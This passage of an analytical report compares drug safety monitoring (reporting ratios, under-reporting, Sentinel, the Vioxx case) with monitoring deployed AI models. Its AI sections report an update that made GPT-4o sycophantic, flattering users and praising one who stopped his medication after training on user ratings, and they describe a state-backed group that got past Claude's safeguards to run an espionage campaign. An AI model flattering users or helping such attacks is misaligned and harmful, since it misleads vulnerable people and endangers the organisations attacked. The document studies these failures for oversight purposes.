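Once a product is on sale, somebody has to notice the faults that testing missed. Suppose a woman's skin turns yellow a month after she starts a new arthritis drug, and her doctor suspects that the drug has damaged her liver. The doctor can report the case to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must send the FDA reports of certain serious reactions within 15 days. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because it depends on somebody suspecting a link and deciding to report it. The FDA codes each report with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so that one doctor's "liver failure" and another's "hepatic failure" count as the same reaction.

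In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database to replace seven older ones, which together had received about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to animal food. It publishes reports as they come in, whereas the old ones published them quarterly. That may save outside researchers up to three months, but it doesn't help with reports that doctors send late or never send.

A report by itself also proves very little, since hepatitis, rather than the drug, may have made the woman ill. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that nobody has verified that the product caused the reported event, and that the number of reports can't be used to estimate how often the event occurs.

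### Comparing reports with reports

Since the database doesn't record how many people took each drug, analysts compare reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked out a simple way to do this with the Yellow Card database, the British collection of suspected reactions. It sorts all the reports into four groups:

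| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is then

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)].

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that mention the harm, divided by the same share for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means the two shares are equal. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2, and a chi-squared test gave a value of at least 4, suggesting that chance was an unlikely explanation. Analysts still use these thresholds, for instance in *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events*, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has built the PRR into its database.

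Two hypothetical drugs each have 1,000 reports in a database with 99,000 reports about other drugs. One causes a rare harm, such as liver failure, and the other increases the rate of a common one, such as heart attacks.

| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the harm with this drug | 20 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 |
| Reports of the harm with other drugs | 200 of 99,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 |
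| PRR | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Reports expected if the drug were like the others | 2 | 50 |
| Excess reports | 18 | 20 |

The second drug has slightly more excess reports, but only the first produces a signal. The second has enough data to pass the other two tests easily, with 70 cases and a chi-squared value of about 8, but it fails the PRR test because heart attacks are common and 20 extra cases add little to the 50 expected anyway. To reach a PRR of 2, the second drug would need 100 reports of heart attacks, 50 more than expected, while the first would need only four reports of liver failure.

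Spontaneous reporting is good at finding harms that rarely occur without the drug, but poor at finding a moderate rise in a common cause of death, even though such a rise may kill far more people. Vioxx caused this kind of harm by raising the risk of heart attacks.

The ratio can also change when the harm doesn't. Suppose a television programme about the first drug prompts another 1,000 people to report nausea. The share of its reports that mention liver failure falls from 2% to 1%, and the PRR drops from 9.9 to about 5. That is still a signal, but a harm with a PRR of 3 would no longer have produced one. If the programme had been about liver failure, doctors might have reported cases they would otherwise have ignored, and the PRR would have gone up.

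When Evans and colleagues tried their method on 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports, it produced 481 signals for the years 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation to determine which were real. That is a manageable five or six per drug.

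In Europe, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses signals that a medicine may be causing harm. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) describes how a regulator or company first checks that a suspected signal is worth pursuing, and a second check confirms it. The committee then decides how urgent the signal is and whether to ask for more data. Companies usually get two months to supply the data, and the committee takes another 60 days to assess them, though it can move faster. It may then recommend a new warning, a further study or no action.

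Reaching that point can take much longer than four months. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* lists several American examples. The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in April 2004, and the FDA issued its first advisory about severe liver injury 21 months later. The first advisory about inflammation of the pancreas with the diabetes drug exenatide came 30 months after the drug went on sale.

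Some of this time is spent waiting for reports to reach the FDA. The same study looked at rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug whose label already warned of a dangerous breakdown of muscle. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) took five to seven months after the drug's release to signal this known risk. If every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared four to seven months sooner.

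### The cases nobody reports

Most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many of them doctors had reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

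Doctors are somewhat more likely to report serious reactions, but most still go unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Across 19 studies that each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

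Under-reporting doesn't necessarily distort the PRR. If doctors report 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. But under-reporting does delay detection, even when it doesn't hide the harm permanently. At a reporting rate of 6%, it takes about 50 cases on average to produce the three reports that Evans and colleagues required, and at 15% it takes 20.

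Multiplying the number of reports cannot correct for under-reporting, because the true reporting rate is too uncertain. Thirty reports would represent 1,500 cases at a reporting rate of 2%, but about 170 at a rate of 18%. Both rates fall within the range that Hazell and Shakir give for the middle half of studies.

### Searching health records

Regulators can search medical records themselves instead of waiting for reports, which is called active surveillance. The FDA's system, Sentinel, began in 2008 and came into full use in 2016. Insurers and health-care organisations convert their patients' records to a common format. The FDA's researchers send each of them the same computer program to run on the records, and each sends back totals rather than patients' files.

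Unlike the reports, Sentinel shows how many people took the drug and provides a comparable group who didn't. If 1% of patients on an older drug have a heart attack within a year, compared with 1.4% of those on a new one, the PRR might be 1.4 and raise no alarm. But in the records of 50,000 patients on each drug, researchers would find about 500 heart attacks with the old drug and 700 with the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

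According to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*, when FDA reviewers find a possible problem in the reports, they follow it up with further studies, which may use Sentinel, before they change a label or restrict a drug.

Sometimes the records contradict the reports. Dabigatran, a blood thinner, went on sale in the United States in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, and the FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger of the FDA checked the reports against records in Sentinel's pilot system and described the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013. New users of dabigatran had bled less often than new users of warfarin. Doctors had been using warfarin for half a century and probably saw little point in reporting that it caused bleeding.

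After that first comparison, a much larger FDA study of Medicare patients adjusted for differences between the two groups and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. Doctors choose drugs to suit the patient, so people on a new drug may be younger or sicker than people on the old one, and researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

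To detect harm as soon as possible, a regulator has to test the data repeatedly as they build up, but each extra test raises the overall chance of a false alarm. That chance is 5% for a single test at the usual 5% significance level, about 19% for ten tests, and about 25% for 20.

The answer is to ask for stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole programme stays at 5%. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health-care organisations that monitors vaccines, has used a method of this kind. Let μ be the number of cases that researchers would expect by now from the background rate, and c the larger number they have found. They calculate

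c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

and raise the alarm if it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, typically around 3.5.

Suppose researchers expected four cases by a certain date. In a single test planned for that date, nine cases would be enough to cause concern. With continuous testing, nine cases give a log-likelihood ratio of only 2.3, which is too low, and researchers would need 11 cases, which give 4.1. Continuous testing therefore requires slightly more cases on any given date, but it may give researchers an answer after two months when they would otherwise have waited a year for their single test.

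### What an AI developer can see

Sentinel uses health insurers' records, which show that a patient had a heart attack but not what he was thinking when he took the pills. An AI developer's records are almost the reverse. They contain the user's conversation with the chatbot but nothing that happens after he closes the window. If he follows the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, the hospital's records won't mention the chatbot, and no common patient number links them to the developer's logs.

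*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information: which companies build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what happens as a result. Different parties tend to hold each kind. When someone practises Spanish with Duolingo's chatbot, Duolingo has the details of how she uses it. OpenAI, which runs the underlying model, also processes her messages but may have promised to keep them private. Neither company would find out if the lessons were wrong. Even with an open-weight model, a cloud company running it for customers could collect some data.

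Stein and colleagues want governments to combine these pieces. They suggest first requesting simple figures, such as how many people use a model, in which industries and for what purposes. Companies may object that the figures would help competitors.

Combining evidence matters most for harms that are common even without the product. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, the judge can trace the mistake to the chatbot without any statistics. But people became suicidal or psychotic long before chatbots existed, so a single death after months of conversation with a chatbot is not enough to tell what would have happened without it.

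Drug regulators have had this problem too. Varenicline, which helps people give up smoking, went on sale in 2006. After reports of suicidal behaviour, the FDA issued an advisory in November 2007 and had a warning added to the label two months later. But smokers already have a raised risk of suicide, and giving up can cause low mood. In 2016 a trial with about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems with varenicline compared with a placebo, and the FDA removed its most prominent warning. Regulators had detected the signal in less than two years, but took about nine more to find out that it was probably a false alarm.

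Nobody has run such a trial for chatbots, and detecting an effect on deaths would require a very large number of users. If a million users normally had a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly the American rate, 140 would be expected to die by suicide each year, and chance alone could move the total anywhere between about 115 and 165. If the chatbot raised the risk by 10%, the 14 additional deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. With records for 10 million users, researchers would expect 1,400 deaths, and another 140 would probably be detectable, provided that they had a good comparison group. Among 800 million users with the same underlying rate, a 10% increase would mean more than 11,000 additional deaths a year, and no existing system would detect them.

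### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, what share of ChatGPT's users show certain signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users the company claimed that month.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
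|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person may appear in more than one row. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could change the figures considerably. For example, if its software wrongly counted one in 2,000 of the users who showed no sign of suicidal intent, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%.

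The figures are still valuable because they show that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT at a dangerous moment in their lives, so what it tells them matters. OpenAI can also use the figures to compare one model's replies with another's. The company reported that its latest update had made replies that fell short of its own standards 65 to 80% less common in these conversations.

OpenAI's figures on suicidal users don't show whether ChatGPT makes anybody suicidal. A crisis line would record a far higher share of suicidal callers, and nobody would conclude that it causes suicide. People may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in despair, and it may talk some of them out of harming themselves while making others worse. Comparing the figures with surveys of the general population doesn't help much, because surveys usually ask whether people have had suicidal thoughts in the past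 year, while OpenAI counted people who revealed them to ChatGPT in a single week.

OpenAI could learn more from its service than a drug company can from its pills. It can randomly assign users to two versions of a model and see which group shows more signs of distress a month later. A difference would be good evidence that one version is worse for people. But the comparison would only cover what users type, so OpenAI would need users' consent and a link to their health records to find out who had been hurt.

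### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI did detect one fault in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, very quickly. The company released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. They posted examples online in which it praised ridiculous business plans and, in one case, congratulated a user who said he had stopped taking his medication. On 27 April Altman conceded that the model had become too sycophantic. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

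The episode lasted about five days, and some 500 million people were using the product every week. It is probably the best example of a fault that is quick to spot and easy to stop, the kind for which monitoring works out better than review.

According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophantic update had done well in the company's standard tests. OpenAI had also tried it on a small number of users, whose behaviour suggested that they liked it. One likely cause of the problem was that OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded it for pleasing them. Measuring whether users are pleased will not detect this fault, because people tend to enjoy flattery and the results improve as the fault gets worse.

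Spontaneous reporting worked, in the form of complaints on social media. People noticed the change because it was sudden and often visible in a single reply. If the model had become a little more flattering each month for a year, fewer people would have noticed. Those most affected might have been the last to complain, since a user who believes ChatGPT's flattery has little reason to report it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed signs of the fault before the release, saying that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because the measurements were good and the users in the trial seemed happy. It has since said that it will treat problems of this kind as grounds for stopping a release even when the measurements look fine. A gate would have had a fair chance of catching the fault (s in the formula was well above zero), but the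 testers who noticed it could not stop the release.

### A spying campaign

Five months later, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Complaints on social media would not have revealed this activity. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had got past Claude's safeguards and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points in each attack.

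Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It closed the accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations and brought in the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

Because Anthropic hosted the model in this case, it could see the attack from the attackers' side. No victim had to connect a break-in to Claude, which they might never have done. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would have seen nothing. Anthropic also used what it learned about how such a campaign works to improve its detection.

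But the monitoring did not prevent the break-ins. The ten days also started when Anthropic noticed the campaign, so they exclude the time the attackers had already had, which is what mattered to the organisations they had broken into. And one discovery isn't enough to tell what share of such campaigns Anthropic finds.

Misuse is hard to find partly because it is rare. Suppose a coding tool has a million sessions a day, and ten of them belong to attackers. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one harmless session in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, many of them from security professionals who test their clients' systems much as an attacker would. Staff then have to find nine real attacks among more than 1,000 alerts. They can identify attacks more accurately by watching accounts over several days, but the attackers can keep using the tool in the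 meantime.

Attackers also adapt, unlike side effects. A drug that damages the liver goes on damaging it in the same way, so doctors recognise the damage more easily once they know about it. A spy who reads Anthropic's report will try something else next time, so a developer can't assume that it will detect attacks faster with experience.

### A reporting system for AI

In both cases the developer saw or heard about the problem, and decided what to do and what to publish. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and two other Stanford researchers, proposes making the reporting of such events systematic. They studied 11 existing reporting systems for medicines, aircraft, cars and computer security, and used them to design one for AI.

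Under Gailmard and colleagues' proposal, developers would have to report a short list of serious events, such as failures that endanger people's safety, malicious behaviour by a model or security breaches. Users and the companies that build on the models could voluntarily report anything else. The compulsory list would start narrow and expand with experience, because a vague list would bring the agency too many trivial reports. Reports about medical devices that use AI would go to the FDA, and those about aviation to the aviation authorities, so that people who understand the field receive them.

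Gailmard and colleagues look closely at why anybody would report, since a developer that admits to a dangerous failure risks a fine and bad publicity. To address the same problem in aviation, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots who report their own mistakes from some penalties, and Gailmard and colleagues credit it with improving the culture of aviation safety. They suggest similar protection for AI developers that report promptly and honestly, unless there was wilful negligence or misconduct. This seems sensible for fines, but if it also stopped victims from suing, it would remove one of the main reasons for a developer to be careful.

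Anthropic's spying case would clearly belong on the compulsory list. GPT-4o's flattery probably would not, at least until somebody was seriously harmed, and then the user or his family would have to see the connection. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on people recognising a reportable event when it happens. A narrow list of dramatic failures is likely to contain the events that developers notice anyway, while slow and common harms would depend on voluntary reporting, which in medicine captures about one in twenty harms.

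They also acknowledge that reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on how much people use the model. Few such figures exist. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident records rarely include exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, so incident counts usually can't be converted into rates. They suggest that registries publish the number of users, the hours of work or the number of times a model has used a tool.

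Published counts of AI incidents look different after accounting for growth in use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) concludes that deployment is getting further ahead of safety, citing Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But ChatGPT alone grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. By that crude measure, use rose eightfold while incidents rose about two and a half times, so incidents per user fell by roughly 70%. That figure is unreliable too, because nobody knows what share of incidents reached the index each year, or whether people now use chatbots for riskier things than in 2023.

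Without exposure figures, an agency could use the PRR to check, for example, whether self-harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one chatbot than of the reports about others. That might well identify an unusually bad model. But the PRR only compares products with one another, so if every chatbot harmed its users in the same way and to the same extent, each would score about 1.

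## Vioxx: five years from approval to withdrawal

The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attack in people who were often already at risk because of their age, and doctors' reports are a poor way to detect that kind of harm. Merck sold the drug from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, and about 80 million people took it. Lawsuits and congressional hearings later revealed much of what Merck and the FDA knew at each date, which makes it possible to separate the time they needed to find the harm from the time they spent arguing about it.

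### 1999: approval on short trials

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes called COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 leaves the stomach poorly protected. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* cites an estimate that ulcers and bleeding caused by these drugs kill 16,500 Americans a year. Vioxx, whose chemical name is rofecoxib, blocks mainly COX-2, so Merck hoped it would spare the stomach.

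The same selectivity was also a reason to worry about the heart. COX-1 helps blood platelets clump, while COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which prevents clumping. A drug that suppresses only prostacyclin may therefore encourage clots. The researchers who designed Merck's next large trial saw part of this problem, as they thought patients on the older drugs might have fewer clots than patients on Vioxx. They had independent committees assess heart problems but planned no separate analysis of the committees' findings.

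The FDA approved Vioxx based on trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease (Karha and Topol, 2004, *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*). Such trials were unlikely to reveal the drug's cardiovascular risk. Suppose 3,000 people had taken Vioxx for four months and another 3,000 had taken a placebo. At the rates researchers later measured, about 15 people on Vioxx and 8 on the placebo would have had a heart attack, a stroke or another clot, and chance can easily produce a difference that size.

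### 2000: five times as many heart attacks

Merck's next trial, VIGOR, enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis between January and July 1999. Half took naproxen, and half took Vioxx at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. After a median of nine months, 56 patients on Vioxx had suffered an ulcer, bleeding or another serious stomach problem, compared with 121 on naproxen. But 20 on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

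Bombardier and colleagues' November 2000 article left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which lowered the relative risk from 5.00 to 4.25. It gave only percentages and presented the result as fewer heart attacks with naproxen, not more with Vioxx. Five years later, the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing cases more than four months before publication.

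Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the cutoff date for the analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Curfman answered that the authors should have sent an update. According to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*, Merck also said that it had told the FDA about the extra cases in 2000 and presented them publicly to the agency's advisers in February 2001. The omission misled the journal's readers, but it can't explain why the FDA was slow to act. Even without the three heart attacks, the relative risk was 4.25, which was already alarming.

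The more important dispute was over what caused the difference. Merck argued that naproxen, which makes platelets less sticky, had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results couldn't rule this out. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, and Karha and Topol point out that nobody had shown it prevented any.

In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) later combined 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen lowers the risk of heart attack by about 14%. On that estimate, the naproxen group would have had between four and five heart attacks without the drug, still far fewer than 20. VIGOR's 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.68 to about 20, and even 1.68 is too large for a 14% reduction to explain.

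Merck acted quickly to protect people in its other trials. In May 2000 it began allowing patients in a bowel polyp trial to take low-dose aspirin for their hearts. This was consistent with Merck's explanation, since patients who need aspirin are at risk if a trial forbids it. But patients outside the trials waited almost two more years for a warning about Vioxx.

A placebo-controlled trial could have settled the matter. VIGOR's investigators had recruited over 8,000 people in about six months. At that speed, and ignoring dropouts, a new trial could have gathered in about a year as much evidence as the polyp trial had by September 2004. If Merck had started one in early 2001, it might have had an answer in 2002. The trial would have needed volunteers who could do without a painkiller, and in one year it would have missed any risk that took longer to appear.

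### 2002: a warning, and conflicting studies

Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA in June 2000 and added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to the label in April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). The FDA had to negotiate the change because it could not order a company to change a label until Congress gave it that power in 2007. Some doctors prescribed Vioxx less after the warning, but sales still reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

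Meanwhile, researchers were comparing patients' records. In 2002 Wayne Ray's team in Tennessee found 1.93 times the usual risk of serious heart disease among new users of high doses. In 2003 Muhammad Mamdani's team in Canada found no increase in heart attacks. In 2004 Daniel Solomon's team found that the risk in the first month of use was 40% higher than with celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug sold as Celebrex. Later that year David Graham, an FDA scientist, reported three times the risk at high doses among 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan.

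Merck dismissed the unfavourable studies as flawed, and they did have weaknesses. Doctors may have given Vioxx to frailer patients because it was easier on the stomach, and Solomon's team found no extra risk after the first 90 days. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) describes a letter that Merck faxed to Australian doctors on 7 September 2004 to reassure them about the drug's effects on the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide three weeks later.

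### 2004: the polyp trial

Merck had been testing whether Vioxx could stop bowel polyps from returning. The trial, called APPROVe, enrolled 2,586 people and compared 25 mg of Vioxx a day with a placebo for three years. Outside experts, who did not know which pills each patient had taken, reviewed every suspected clot. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported these confirmed cases:

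| Time since starting | Vioxx: patients (per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: patients (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Second 18 months | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 in the Vioxx group and 9 in the placebo group. Ten people died in each group. The safety board and steering committee recommended ending the trial about two months early, and Merck took the drug off the market.

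Merck said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which would mean that people who had taken Vioxx briefly had little to fear. The table supports this only weakly. The rate on Vioxx rose only modestly in the second half of the trial, while the rate on the placebo fell by two-thirds, and with only six cases in the placebo group that fall could easily be due to chance. Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, followed patients for longer and found that the relative risk had not changed much over time. They concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase. In VIGOR, too, the two groups' rates of heart problems and strokes had started to diverge within about a month.

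### Why doctors' reports didn't reveal it

At the rates seen in APPROVe, a family doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen about three heart attacks, strokes or other clots every two years, compared with one or two if those patients had not taken the drug. No doctor could notice that difference. Nor could she tell which of the patients who had clots would have stayed well without Vioxx, since about half of the 46 people who had clots on the drug in APPROVe would probably have had them anyway.

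Doctors also had other ways to explain heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, examined British records of 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Their average age was 74, and more than 40% already had high blood pressure. A doctor who blames a heart attack on blood pressure doesn't file a report about a painkiller. Even if she does, heart attacks are so common in the database of reports that hers will barely change the reporting ratio.

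Moslemzadeh and colleagues went through the British records year by year to see when a regulator could have found the harm. When they compared patients who fell ill with similar patients who hadn't, the risk became statistically significant after three years. When they compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before falling ill with that patient's earlier use, the risk became significant after two. Danish researchers got 1.5 or 3.5 years, depending on the method. Patadia and colleagues found the signal in European health records four years earlier than in the World Health Organization's database of reports.

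These replays probably make the method look better than it would have been in practice. The researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator watching hundreds of drugs would have had many false alarms to check. Comparing patients with their own past also exaggerates the risk of a drug whose use is growing, as Vioxx's was at first. The two British methods also gave different estimates of the increase in risk, 18% over the whole period from one and 83% from the other.

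A system that tests its data continuously needs far more cases to detect a small increase in risk than a large one. With the alarm limit of 3.5 from the vaccine example, a drug that doubles the risk sets off the alarm at about 19 cases, when researchers expected between nine and ten. If the increase is only 18%, the alarm needs roughly 270 cases, against 229 expected. With millions of patients, a health system could collect that many cases quickly. But if its estimate of the background rate were 18% too low, a harmless drug would set off the same alarm.

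### When was the evidence strong enough?

Jüni and colleagues combined the results of randomised trials in the order they became available. In the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients on other painkillers or a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

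In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues published a similar analysis of 30 trials, some of them unpublished, in which Merck had compared Vioxx with a placebo in a total of 20,152 people. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that 21 of these trials had finished by December 2000. In those trials, according to HealthDay, patients on Vioxx had 2.18 times the rate of clots or death of patients on the placebo. With data up to June 2001 the ratio was 1.35, which suggests that the first figure depended on few cases. The ratio then rose slightly, to 1.39 in April 2002 and 1.43 by the withdrawal.

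Merck had a reasonable defence against the charge that it should have withdrawn Vioxx in 2000. Bresalier and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, cite a pooled analysis of 23 earlier trials with more than 28,000 patients. It found no significant increase in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. Jüni and colleagues' own figures partly support this. In the placebo-controlled trials, they found almost no difference in heart attacks (relative risk 1.04), but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials couldn't rule out a tripled risk.

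VIGOR also gave doctors a reason to keep prescribing the drug. For every 1,000 patients who took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, Vioxx prevented about 24 serious stomach problems, eight of them severe, and led to about six more heart attacks. A patient with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart might sensibly have accepted that trade-off if he had known about it.

The evidence at the end of 2000 therefore justified a prominent warning and a placebo-controlled trial of heart safety, even if it didn't yet justify withdrawal. Merck argued that the evidence was too weak to show harm, and the FDA did not require it to test whether Vioxx was harmful. Merck also controlled much of that evidence. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes Jeffrey Lisse, first author of another Vioxx trial, recalling that ["Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial"]. Merck's staff wrote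 the first draft of the paper and sent it to him for editing.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

In 2005 Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An estimate like this multiplies three numbers:

extra cases = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1).

American pharmacies filled about 107 million prescriptions for Vioxx, about 18% of them for high doses. If each prescription lasted a month, that comes to 8.9 million patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92 at ordinary doses in APPROVe and 5 at high doses in VIGOR. With a background rate of 7 to 11 serious heart problems per 1,000 patient-years, those risks imply about 91,000 to 143,000 extra cases, which is close to the published range.

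The result is sensitive to all of these assumptions. Nearly half of the extra cases are among high-dose users, whose relative risk was calculated from only 24 heart attacks in VIGOR. Using the lowest ratio in VIGOR's confidence interval reduces the total to between 55,000 and 86,000. The total depends as much on the background rate, which was only 3.6 per 1,000 in APPROVe's placebo group. That rate would give about 47,000 cases, but those volunteers were 59 on average and many Vioxx users were older.

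*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites Graham's study for an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. That estimate is less certain than the number of cases, because neither VIGOR nor APPROVe found more deaths from heart disease and stroke among patients taking Vioxx. The trials may have been too small to show a difference.

An earlier FDA report by Graham gave a much lower figure, about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths. It estimated how many cases would have been avoided if patients had taken celecoxib instead of Vioxx. This is the fairer comparison for judging the decision to leave Vioxx on sale, because most people with arthritis would have taken something else for the pain. But it leaves out any harm that celecoxib would also have caused.

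Celecoxib, another COX-2 drug, probably does some harm to the heart. NEJM Clinician reports that in a placebo-controlled trial, 16 of 685 people on a lower dose of celecoxib died of heart disease or had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, compared with 7 of 679 on the placebo. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 to allow Vioxx back on the market, but Merck never brought it back. In April, the FDA concluded that all the COX-2 drugs it had approved raised the risk, but that the evidence did not show them to be clearly worse for the heart than the older painkillers. It asked for stronger warnings on the whole class.

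The narrow vote makes it harder to call the years of sale a simple mistake. But it doesn't excuse the lack of a clear warning, because the advisers who favoured the drug's return were judging it after doctors had learned of its risks.

### Where the five years went

How much of the delay was slow detection depends on when one thinks Merck and the FDA had enough evidence to recognise the harm:

| Date of recognition | Detection delay | Response delay |
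|---|---|---|
| June 2000: Merck submits VIGOR to the FDA | 13 months | 51 months |
| December 2000: the combined trials show a doubled risk | 19 months | 45 months |
| April 2002: the label carries a warning | 35 months | 29 months |
| September 2004: APPROVe ends | 64 months | None |

Merck's account fits the last row of the table, while the company's harshest critics would choose the first. December 2000 seems the fairest date for when there was a strong signal of danger, though not proof. On that view, most of the delay came after anyone who combined the trials could have seen the danger.

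Three separate failures contributed. The FDA approved Vioxx without requiring a trial long enough, or in patients frail enough, to test the drug's effect on the heart. After approval, doctors' reports could not reveal the harm, so detection depended on trials that Merck had designed for other purposes. When VIGOR produced a signal, neither Merck nor the FDA started the trial that would have resolved it.

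Of these failures, the second applies most clearly to a hosted AI model. If long conversations with a chatbot made depression slightly more common, its developer would be in the same position as the doctor with 100 patients. A randomised comparison could reveal the harm, as APPROVe did for Vioxx, but only if somebody decided to run one.

The first failure also applies, because no American regulator requires a developer to test for slow harms to users before release. The third applies too, though less obviously. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but Merck also stopped selling Vioxx worldwide as soon as it decided to. It had spent the previous four years defending an innocent explanation for the heart attacks, and an AI developer with a profitable model would have the same financial reason to prefer an innocent explanation for harms.

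## Whether duties that fall due after release are carried out

A policy of reviewing products less before release and monitoring them more afterwards works only if someone does the monitoring. By then the company is earning money from the product and could lose that income if the results are bad. American drug regulators have dealt with companies in this position for decades. For example, after the VIGOR trial raised concerns about Vioxx in 2000, the FDA could ask Merck to run a trial of heart safety but could not order one.

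### Requirements and commitments

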